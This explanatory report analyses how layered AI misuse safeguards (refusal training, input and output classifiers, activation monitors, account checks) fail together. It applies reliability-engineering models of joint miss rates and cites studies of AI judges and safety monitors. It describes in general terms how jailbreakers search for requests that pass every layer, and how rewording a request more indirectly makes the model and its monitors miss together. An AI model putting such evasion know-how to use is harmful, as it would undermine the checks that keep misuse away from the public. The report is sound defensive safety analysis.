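# Choosing dependence assumptions for AI safeguards that face both attackers and ordinary users

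## Layered safeguards and the three kinds of harmful request they face

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to prevent serious misuse, such as getting help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers use several at once and count on one to catch what another misses. Engineers call this defense in depth, and nuclear power plants depend on the same principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey for policymakers, gives the example of a model that has safety training and is also protected by input filters, output filters and content monitors.

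A safeguard stack is the set of safeguards around one AI system, and each safeguard is a layer. A harmful request gets through the stack only if every layer misses it. How often that happens depends on how good the layers are and on whether they tend to miss the same things. Developers routinely measure the quality of single layers, but they know much less about the overlap in what they miss, which may vary with the kind of person making the request.

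### What a typical stack contains

The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse requests that their policies prohibit. The next layer is a set of classifiers, which are usually smaller AI systems. An input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the reply, and either can block the exchange. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers as standard for the most capable models, because refusal training alone does not prevent all misuse. The outermost layer is account checks, which review a user's activity over time and can lead to a ban.

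OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, shows how these parts fit together. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes) as it writes. If they resemble patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the reply until a separate check determines whether to block it. A two-tier monitor covers all conversations. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model assesses them and blocks dangerous replies. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may face closer review, tighter restrictions or suspension.

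*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who also verifies users' identities, so that a banned user cannot easily open a new account. The developer retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks.

Unlike the other layers, account checks need a history of activity. OpenAI explains on a help page that a high volume of risky requests can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends for a while. Such a layer can use the pattern of requests when somebody tries thirty times in an evening, but it has almost no evidence to use when one harmful request arrives from an account with an ordinary past. A system with four layers may therefore have only three that are effective against that request.

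### What the layers are worth together

To credit a stack of safeguards is to claim that it stops more than its best layer would stop alone. Developers openly make this claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "a safety stack that is more than the sum of its parts". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that none of the company's safety mechanisms is a perfect defense alone, but holds that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Neither statement quantifies the gain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

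The number would come from two kinds of miss rate. A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through when tested alone. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through, and it determines how much harm reaches the world.

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of 10,000 harmful requests, or 500. If their misses are independent, the second layer lets through 5% of the 500 requests that the first missed, which leaves 25, or 0.25% of the total. If both layers miss the same 500 requests, the second catches nothing that the first let through, and the joint miss rate is 5%. The joint miss rates differ by a factor of 20, but testing either layer on its own gives a miss rate of 5% in both cases, so no amount of single-layer testing can distinguish them.

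Calculating a joint miss rate from the layers' individual miss rates therefore requires a dependence assumption, a claim about how their misses overlap. Under independence, misses are unrelated, so the rates multiply, which gives the 0.25%. Under worst-case dependence, misses overlap as much as they can, so the joint miss rate equals the lowest single miss rate in the stack, which gives the 5%. Real stacks can fall anywhere between the two, and can do better than independence if one layer is strong where the other is weak.

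If we assume that safeguards fail independently, we can greatly underestimate how often they miss the same action that should be blocked. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) examined safeguards that approve or block the actions of AI agents, which are models that can operate software. On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two AI judges each missed 10.5%. Independence predicts that both would miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2% together. The assumption was accurate for a judge paired with a plain list of text-matching rules, where it predicted 1.4% and the measured rate was 1.3%.

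Yang also shows that a layer's own score can be misleading. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth. But adding them to a stack that already had three judges stopped nothing new, because the judges already caught the additional actions these rules caught. Drawing on older work on combining classifiers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) state in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that stacking layers helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs.

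Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point with more extreme numbers in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single technique. If the ten always fail together, the chance is 10%, which is ten times higher than with the single technique.

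Dung and Mai study alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system's own behavior safe. They are concerned with catastrophe rather than with filters that let bad requests through. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them and found that the techniques that are easiest to adopt, including training on human feedback, share almost all of their weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory, but its logic also applies to deployed safeguards. In practice, a less accurate layer can be worth more than a more accurate one if its failures overlap less with those of the other layers.

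For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible precaution, but safeguards trained separately can still fail together. Yang's four judges came from two companies, and all six pairs missed together significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

### Three ways a harmful request comes about

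Anthropic notes that classifiers sometimes overlook dangerous content, and that sometimes a user jailbreaks them, which means finding a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. There is no obvious reason why the layers' misses should overlap to the same degree in both cases, so it helps to sort harmful requests into threat populations, groups of requests that came about in the same way.

Incidental requests are harmful or borderline requests from people who aren't trying to get past safeguards. For example, a historian might have an innocent reason to ask for a translation of a wartime letter that includes harmful material, such as a description of how the writer's unit made its explosives. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) studies this situation and notes that research on misuse has mostly looked at explicitly harmful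 instructions.

A casual misuser wants something the safeguards should stop, but has no skill or method for getting past them. For example, a student asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of an exam. When the model declines, the student rewords the request, tries once more with a sadder story, and gives up.

Determined attackers search systematically for requests that the safeguards let through, keeping track of what worked and trying variations of it. A harmless example is a red team, testers whom the developer pays to break the safeguards before real attackers do. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's red teamers as working against all of its defenses at once, "just like a determined and well-resourced adversary might".

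The red team also shows why requests are sorted by how they were produced rather than by who sent them. Its members mean no harm, yet their requests are as hard to stop as a criminal's because the same kind of search produced them. A bored teenager who copies a working jailbreak from a forum has done no searching, but the request still belongs with the determined population because it came from somebody else's search. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by rating how much skilled prompting and how many retries a jailbreak needs separately from how easily other people can get it.

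Experimental evidence supports looking at the request rather than the purpose behind it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent the same. The model under test answered 12 of the requests in the blunt version and 340 in the indirect one. Every monitor in the study also flagged fewer of the indirect versions. Changing only the wording therefore made the model and its monitors more likely to fail together.

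### Optimization pressure

The three populations differ in optimization pressure, the amount of search against the safeguards that went into producing a request. For an incidental request it is zero, because the historian would have sent the same letter if the service had no safeguards. For a casual misuser it is low, because only two or three refusals have shaped the final wording. A determined attacker may make thousands of attempts, most of them generated by a computer.

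Developers already measure something close to this. OpenAI reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks as a function of the number of attempts an attacker gets. With *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so its score falls as *n* grows. That test covers only one layer, the model without its classifiers. Clymer and colleagues measure effort in time instead, and relate the hours a tester spends evading the safeguards to the number of harmful requests the tester gets fulfilled. At the high end of effort, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for jailbreaks that would work across many prohibited requests in GPT-5.6.

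Attempts, hours and computing time do not convert neatly into one another. The attacker's information also matters. OpenAI's internal testers could often read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies, so they learned more from each attempt than an outsider would have. Pressure is also different from expertise. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a misuse attempt only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it. The same novice could start with a casual request and be searching methodically within a month.

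The scale has no natural breaks, so any line between a persistent casual misuser and a lazy attacker is a convention. The line is still useful because search changes why layers miss the same request. Without search, two layers both miss a request because it happens to be hard for both. An attacker who searches discards whatever any layer catches and keeps what passes them all, which selects for joint misses.

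### One assumption or three

A developer who wants to claim credit for layered safeguards has to decide whether to use one dependence assumption for all three kinds of harmful request or a separate one for each.

Assuming that the layers fail independently for every user is too optimistic. It puts the joint miss rate of the two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests at 0.25%, even against an attacker who can search for weeks and needs only one request that passes both.

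Assuming worst-case dependence for everyone guards against that mistake, but it gives credit only to the best layer. A cheap second classifier then looks worthless even if it would stop most of the accidental requests that the best layer misses. The developer may also tighten the best layer to make up the apparent shortfall, which would block more legitimate requests from ordinary users. Anthropic accepted that kind of overblocking for other reasons when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, and the stricter classifier it added in June 2026 flagged even more routine coding work.

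Separate assumptions for each population could avoid both errors, but the developer would have to know roughly how much of the harmful traffic comes from each one and trust that requests which look accidental really are. Each assumption would also need its own evidence. Assigning independence to the historian and the worst case to the attacker without that evidence would be risky. Yang's two judges missed together nearly five times as often as independence predicts, even though nobody was adapting requests to get past them.

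## The range of assumptions about how layers fail together

Two layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests can have a joint miss rate anywhere between zero and 5%. Reliability engineers have long had to choose a figure within such a range, because a nuclear plant may rely on two pumps, or two operators, to back each other up. Their rules apply to safeguards with little change, and range from assuming independence, the least cautious, to assuming worst-case dependence.

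### The product rule

Under independence, the single miss rates multiply:

joint = p1 · p2

Adding a third layer with a 5% miss rate lowers the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.0125%, and adding a fourth lowers it to 0.000625%, or one harmful request in 160,000.

That steep decline makes the rule attractive to designers. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and gives the chance of an attack passing all of them as "the product of each layer's individual failure probability", on the grounds that the layers have independent designs. In a simulation, four of the seven layers together detected 72.9% of adversarial scenarios and missed 27.1%. Under the product rule, four equally good layers would miss that many only if each missed about 72% on its own. Either the layers were individually weak or their misses overlapped, and we can't tell which from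 the combined figure.

Misses can still be correlated when layers are designed separately, as with Yang's judges. Eslamimehr (2026), who proposes the *SAGE* safety architecture for generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together.

### Correlated misses

The correlation φ measures how far a pair of layers departs from independence. Write 1 when a layer misses a request and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of the two layers' results is then the joint miss rate minus p1·p2. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p1(1−p1)) and √(p2(1−p2)), gives φ. Rearranged, this becomes

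joint = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two layers, whatever makes them fail together. For two layers that each miss 5%, it reduces to 0.25% + φ · 4.75%. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 0.73%, almost three times the 0.25% expected if the layers failed independently. A correlation of 0.5 gives 2.6%, and a correlation of 1 gives 5%.

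Measured values of φ vary a great deal. In Yang's *Evaluate the Stack*, φ was about 0.43 between the two AI judges and close to zero between a judge and text-matching rules.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found a much higher φ, 0.92, among AI agents doing retail and financial tasks. In 6,000 tasks, one agent handed its work to a second agent running the same model, and fixed code rather than an AI judge scored the results. The agents failed 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed 36.3%. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent passing on bad work, but failures also overlapped strongly in other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output. These were working agents rather than safeguards, so the 0.92 does not carry over to safeguards, but the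 result shows that a second copy of the same model can add very little as a check.

The possible range of φ depends on the layers' miss rates, so a value measured on one pair can mislead when applied to another. If one layer misses 5% and the other 20%, they can jointly miss at most 5%. At that maximum φ is 0.46, which looks moderate but is the worst case for that pair.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran into this problem when they replaced the second agent. φ was 0.75 with a weaker model from the same vendor and 0.82 with a model from another vendor, because the weaker model failed more often, which lowered φ. The odds ratio, a measure of association that does not shift with failure rates in this way, did not differ reliably between the two replacements, so the gap in φ is not evidence that changing vendors made the overlap worse.

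### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often model the shared cause of failures instead of the correlation between them. In a common-cause failure, several components fail for the same reason, such as a flood that disables two pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the effect of redundancy.

The simplest model splits each component's failures into two parts. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, a share β comes from the common cause and the remaining 1 − β is random. The common cause makes all the components fail at once, while the random failures coincide only by chance. For two layers with the same miss rate p, this gives approximately

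joint ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

Suppose two layers each miss 500 of 10,000 harmful requests, and 10% of each layer's misses have a shared cause. Both layers then miss the same 50 requests for that reason, and their other 450 misses overlap by chance in about 20 cases. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.7%, nearly three times the product of the individual miss rates (0.25%), although 90% of each layer's misses are independent of the other layer.

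*Beta Factor Model*, documentation from PTC, another reliability software vendor, leaves out chance overlaps, which would reduce the estimate to 0.5%. This matters little for pumps that fail once in a thousand demands, because two random failures almost never coincide. But for safeguards that miss several percent of requests, it leaves more than a quarter of the joint misses out of the estimate, so the term for chance overlaps should stay in.

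For safeguards, the shared cause of failure may be a kind of request rather than an event. If a company's written policy omits a category of harm, every layer trained on that policy is likely to let requests in that category through.

### THERP's levels of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with human error. If an operator misreads a gauge, a colleague who checks the reading may make the same mistake, especially if the two stand together and trust each other. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, wrote that among human events dependence "is the rule rather than the exception". Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation for the probability that a second task fails given that the first has failed, in terms of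 p, the second task's failure probability on its own.

Applied to two layers that each miss 5%, the equations give these results:

| Level of dependence | Second layer's miss rate after a first miss | At p = 5% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 9.75% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

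In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) show that the five equations are one formula, a + (1 − a)·p, with the weight a set to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. When both layers have the same miss rate, a equals φ, so THERP's levels are five fixed correlations. Yang's two AI judges, with a correlation of 0.43, would fall just below high dependence.

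The label "low" can be misleading for very reliable layers. If two layers each miss 0.1%, independence gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, and low dependence gives about 51 in a million.

In THERP, the analyst chooses the level of dependence from the circumstances, such as how closely the tasks are related in function, space and time. Dependence might be rated high for two checks by the same person in the same minute, and low for checks by different people on different days. This is a useful precedent for safeguards, where an analyst could choose a level for each threat population, with a higher one for determined attackers than for incidental requests. However, THERP's analysts look mainly at the relationship between the tasks, whereas the two safeguard layers stay the same and only the source of the requests changes.

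A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) comes closer to this. The NRC asks analysts to work out how the first failure changes the context for the next action, then recalculate the probability of a second failure in that context. For safeguards, analysts would similarly ask what the first layer's miss reveals about the request. The request may be hard for any safeguard to catch, or it may come from someone who has been searching for a way through.

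THERP supports the practice of choosing levels better than it supports the numbers. Yang and Park report that the weights never had a documented technical basis, and that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades even though the handbook itself recommended revising them. They propose to estimate a from data instead:

a = (m − w·k) / (w·(1 − k))

Here w is the number of trials in which the first action failed, m is the number in which both failed, and k is the second action's failure probability without dependence. A safeguard team could use the same formula on requests it has run through both layers.

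Yang and Park estimated the dependence between actions taken by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, and they conclude that no single level describes the dependence between human actions. The data are too limited to show that dependence is usually high, since each pair had only 12 to 16 trials. No first action failed more than five times and every listed pair had at least one joint failure, so no estimate could have come out much below 20%.

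### The worst case

The Fréchet bounds require no assumption about dependence at all. They give the lowest and highest joint miss rates that are possible with the given single miss rates:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint ≤ min(p1, p2)

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because every request that both layers miss counts toward each layer's own miss rate. It reaches this upper bound when the other layer also misses every request that the better layer misses.

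The lower bound on the joint miss rate follows from counting. If two layers each miss 60% of requests, they must both miss at least 20%, because their misses add up to 120%. If each misses 5%, the joint miss rate can be zero. The layers would then have to fail on entirely different requests, by design or by luck, and φ would be slightly negative, at about −0.05.

THERP's equations can also give results outside these bounds when the layers' miss rates differ. Suppose the first layer misses 20% of requests and the second misses 5%. Under complete dependence, the equations give a joint miss rate of 20%, which is impossible because the second layer misses only 5% of all requests. An analyst can avoid this by starting the calculation from the layer with the lower miss rate.

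Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the Fréchet bounds to any two controls by default, unless a test with both controls degraded has shown that they fail independently. If one control fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, the product rule gives a 2% chance that both fail, while Srivastava would record a range from zero to 10%. This default is the opposite of Patil's starting point, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer who wants credit for the second layer.

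### More than two layers

The rules diverge further as layers are added. With four layers that each miss 5%, the product rule gives a combined miss rate of 0.000625%, while worst-case dependence still gives 5%. If each layer has high dependence on the one before it, THERP gives about 0.7%, because each added layer roughly halves that rate.

A shared cause produces a different pattern. Eslamimehr supposes that some common condition affects a share γ of cases, and that outside those cases the layers miss independently at rates ε1, ε2 and so on. Then

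joint ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · ε1 · ε2 · …

The proof has two cases. When the shared cause is present, the worst possibility is that every layer misses, and when it is absent, the product rule applies.

If 50 of 10,000 harmful requests belong to a category the company's policy omits, γ is 0.5%. If each layer also misses 5% of the rest, the bound is 0.75% with two layers, 0.51% with three and 0.5006% with four. Further layers barely lower the bound, because they stop only requests that the shared cause does not affect. At four layers, the bound is already 800 times what the product rule gives.

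If the shared cause defeats every layer, the joint miss rate is at least γ. If it only weakens them, the joint miss rate may be lower than γ, but the developer cannot prove this from γ and the separate miss rates. So while γ is 0.5%, the developer cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below 0.1%, however good the individual layers become. The developer would have to reduce γ, for example by adding a layer that does not depend on the incomplete policy.

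Eslamimehr takes this as the formal argument for using diverse vendors, training data and types of input. The experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues support only part of that advice. Replacing one of two identical models with a different one reduced the association between failures in all six comparisons, but choosing that second model from another vendor had no consistent additional effect.

With three or more layers, knowing exactly how every pair performs is not enough to determine the joint miss rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two hypothetical systems of three components. In both, each component succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, but all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one system and 33.0% in the other. Distinguishing the two systems requires data on how all three components perform together.

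Pairwise data can still lower the worst-case bound. A request that gets through the whole stack must get through every pair of layers, so the stack's joint miss rate cannot exceed that of any pair. If three layers each miss 5% of a set of requests and tests show that two of them jointly miss 0.7%, the whole stack misses at most 0.7% of the set.

### Systems in which every part must succeed

A safeguard stack needs only one layer to catch a harmful request, but a user with a harmless request gets an answer only if no layer wrongly blocks it. Overlapping failures therefore help ordinary users, because fewer of them lose out if all the layers wrongly block the same few requests than if each layer blocks different ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when two components must both work and their failures are positively correlated, the product rule is the cautious choice. Under the same correlation,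 the rule overstates how well a stack stops harmful requests.

Without any assumption about dependence, the guarantee for such a system is

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pm − (m − 1))

where each p is now a component's probability of success and m is the number of components. Four layers that each let through 98% of harmless requests will together let through at least 92%. But if the system has four components that each succeed only 75% of the time, the guarantee is zero, since each could fail on a different quarter of the cases.

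Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) face this limit in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, which describes a design for AI agents that must pass three separate safety stages. They note that this kind of bound is informative only when each stage's own probability of holding is high enough. Otherwise the calculation needs conditional probabilities, which are how often the second stage holds when the first has held, and how often the third holds when both have.

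Measuring how components succeed together can recover part of the lost guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four agents using the same model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. They then calculated the success rate they could have guaranteed from less complete data, without using that figure. This guarantee is the lowest overall success rate among all patterns of joint success that fit the measurements, allowing for sampling error.

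The success rates of single agents and pairs were enough to guarantee that all four agents would succeed at least 24.55% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.16%. It was still low mostly because the sample was small. If the rates for single agents and pairs had been exact, they would have put the rate at which all four succeed between 50.8% and 55.7%.

The same method works for joint misses, except that it calculates the highest possible rate instead of the lowest. It is most useful when a developer has tested layers in pairs or threes but never all together. A developer who can run every layer on the same requests can count the joint misses directly.

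### What each rule needs as input

All of these rules start from the single miss rates. The product rule and the Fréchet bounds need nothing else, so they are the easiest to apply. The φ identity also needs a correlation measured on the same two layers. The beta factor and Eslamimehr's bound need an estimate of the shared-cause share, and THERP needs either an analyst's judgment or counts of joint failures. Nuclear analysts can base such estimates on databases of past equipment failures, while Eslamimehr proposes that AI developers get theirs from red-team exercises and tests of how performance drifts.

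For a larger number of layers, an analyst may prefer to fit a copula, which describes mathematically how several quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, recommends bounds like Fréchet's when the evidence does not justify choosing a particular copula. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted a standard copula to data from the imaginary system whose true success rate was 33.0%, and calculated a lower limit that should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct in 36% of runs with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000. The copula had the wrong shape, which single and pairwise rates could not reveal, so more data only narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

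Sampling error also affects each layer's measured miss rate, and therefore the result of every rule. Srivastava calculates that a control must pass 299 independent trials without a failure to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. It must pass 2,995 to support a claim of less than 0.1%. A cautious worst-case estimate therefore uses the upper end of the confidence interval for each layer's miss rate.

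The larger risk is that the miss rates come from the wrong population. As Iskandar explains, a dependence assumption changes only how the layers' individual miss rates combine. Assuming worst-case dependence therefore protects against overlap between the layers' failures, but not against errors in the miss rates.

Suppose a developer tests two layers on 900 incidental requests and 100 requests from determined attackers. Each layer misses 1% of the incidental requests and 41% of the attackers' requests, which is 50 of the 1,000 requests, or 5%. Assuming worst-case dependence correctly limits the joint miss rate for this mixture to 5%. That limit is far too low for the attackers' requests alone, where the joint miss rate could be as high as 41%, and at least five times too high for the incidental requests, where it cannot exceed 1%.

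Karne's experiment shows how much a real miss rate can change. The model answered 1.9% of the blunt requests and 53% of the indirect ones. A worst-case limit of 1.9% based on the blunt requests therefore fails on the indirect ones. No dependence assumption can fix this, because the developer has to measure the layers again on the indirect requests. A determined attacker can keep changing the miss rates in this way, so Srivastava limits any result about misuse to the level of effort and the version of the system that the developer tested.

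## Why layers fail together on accidental and borderline requests

Two layers can miss the same incidental request because it is hard to recognize as harmful, even though the person who sent it is not searching for a way past the safeguards. The absence of an attacker is therefore not enough reason to assume that the layers fail independently. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

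### The first experiment on independent failure

Engineers who build critical software sometimes have several teams write the same program, then run all the versions and take a majority vote. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports the first experiment designed to test whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

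Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test much more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Modelling software design diversity*, a 2001 review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports that later experiments also found that versions fail together. The review adds that redundancy still improved reliability. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single versions.

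### How uneven difficulty creates correlation

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows mathematically why separately developed programs do not fail independently. In terms of safeguards, let θ(x) be the probability that a layer misses request x. A finished layer may always give the same answer to the same request, so Eckhardt and Lee define this probability over all the versions that developers might have built to the same specification. If 30% of those versions would miss x, then θ(x) is 0.3.

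Suppose two layers have the same θ(x) and that, on any particular request, one layer's result has no effect on the other's. The chance that both miss x is then θ(x)². Writing E for the average over all requests, the single and joint miss rates are

p = E[θ]

joint = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between requests, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

joint = p² + Var(θ)

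The product rule gives only p² and leaves out the variance term. Because a variance is never negative, two such layers can never do better on average than independence predicts. They match it only if every request that actually arrives is equally hard.

For example, suppose that each layer misses 2% of easy requests and 32% of hard ones:

| Requests | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
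|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | 3.6 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 320 | 102.4 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 106 |

Each layer misses 5% of requests, so if their misses were independent overall, both layers would miss 25 of 10,000 requests. They both miss 106, even though the layers are independent on each individual request, because a request that the first layer misses is more likely to be hard. Hard requests make up 10% of the total but 64% of the first layer's misses, so the second layer misses 21% of what the first lets through, instead of 5%.

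Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives the correlation between the layers' misses:

φ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, φ is 0.17. If difficulty were all or nothing, so that every layer missed the same 5% of requests and none of the others, φ would be 1. Worst-case dependence can therefore arise without an attacker.

Uneven difficulty also limits how much extra layers help. With n such layers, the joint miss rate is E[θⁿ]. A third layer in the example would lower it to 0.33% and a fourth to 0.10%, while the product rule gives 0.0125% and 0.000625%. Nearly all requests that get past the first two layers are hard, so each new layer stops only about 68% of those that reach it.

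The product rule is least accurate when failures come from a small share of the inputs. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one type of input makes up 99% of use, and no version developers might write fails on it. Four rare types make up the other 1%, and between 10% and 70% of versions fail on each of them. A single version fails 0.58% of the time on average, and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time. The product rule gives 0.0034%, too low by a factor of 110. Safeguards face a similar pattern if most harmful requests are blunt and easy to catch but a few are not.

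The variance depends on both the layers and the requests they receive. The same two layers can therefore have a different φ for incidental requests than for casual misusers, and a correlation measured on one population may be wrong for the other.

The model is more useful for explaining correlation than for predicting it. Estimating θ(x) directly would require many independently built layers, and the formula describes the average pair, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure dependence rather than assume it.

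### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption to study versions that developers build by different methods. If layers A and B have difficulty profiles θA(x) and θB(x), then

joint = E[θA · θB] = pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

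The covariance is positive if requests that are hard for layer A tend to be hard for layer B, negative if they tend to be easy for layer B, and zero if the two profiles are unrelated.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are hard only for A, another 1,000 are hard only for B, and 8,000 are easy for both. If each layer again misses 32% of its hard requests and 2% of the others, it still misses 5% overall. But only about 16 requests get past both layers, fewer than the 25 expected if they failed independently.

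This does not justify assuming a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to defend assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

Using different methods can still help when the covariance is positive, because the covariance will usually be smaller than for two layers of the same kind. But the second method must be good enough. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if method B produces much less reliable versions than method A, one version from each can be worse than two from A.

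### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang compared similar and dissimilar layers when nobody was attacking them. The study used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, each labeled as one that safeguards should allow, warn about or block. They should block 560 of them. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for fixed patterns in the action's text. The other four were AI judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

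Two judges shared many more misses than independence predicts, while the rule layer and a judge shared about as many as it predicts. This contrast held across all ten pairs:

| | Rule layer and a judge (4 pairs) | Two judges (6 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| φ, if escalations count as caught | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| φ, if escalations count as missed | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
| Equivalent layers, if escalations count as caught | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.21 to 1.57 |
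| Equivalent layers, if escalations count as missed | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

An escalation is a verdict that sends the action to a human reviewer. The last two rows use Yang's measure of "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges that each missed 10.5% and together missed 5.2%, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. Three judges from the same vendor were equivalent to 1.46 independent layers, and all four judges to 1.65, with escalations counted as misses.

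On that count, all four judges together let through 19 dangerous actions, while the rule layer paired with any single judge let through between 7 and 14. If escalations count as catches, the four judges let through 5 and the pairs let through between 2 and 10, so pairing rules with a judge is no longer always better.

The counting rule matters because the OpenAI judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% when escalations counted as caught and 9.8% when they did not. Yang found that counting escalations as caught changed five conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that escalated more. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so reported both versions. For a chatbot, counting escalations as misses is more appropriate if reviewers read a flagged conversation only after the user has received the reply.

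Independence also helps little if a layer misses many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed about 6% of them in two of the three collections that Yang used, but its developers had tuned it on one and added rules after seeing its failures on the other. In the third, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target, it missed 52.9%. Even if its misses were independent of a judge's, adding it there would only cut the judge's misses roughly in half.

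The contrast between rule-judge pairs and judge-judge pairs was weaker on data from another research team. Yang tested the rules and three judges on 558 risky code snippets, and every layer missed most of them. The rule-judge pairs fell a little under halfway between complete overlap and independence, so φ for such pairs is not always near zero. The judge-judge pairs still overlapped more.

The correlations were more stable than the miss rates when Yang repeated the main test with other model versions. One judge missed 95 dangerous actions in the original run, but an earlier version of that model missed only 21. The φ for pairs of judges still ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 with escalations counted as misses, and it stayed near zero for pairs that included the rule layer. Using a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, did not noticeably reduce the overlap between judges.

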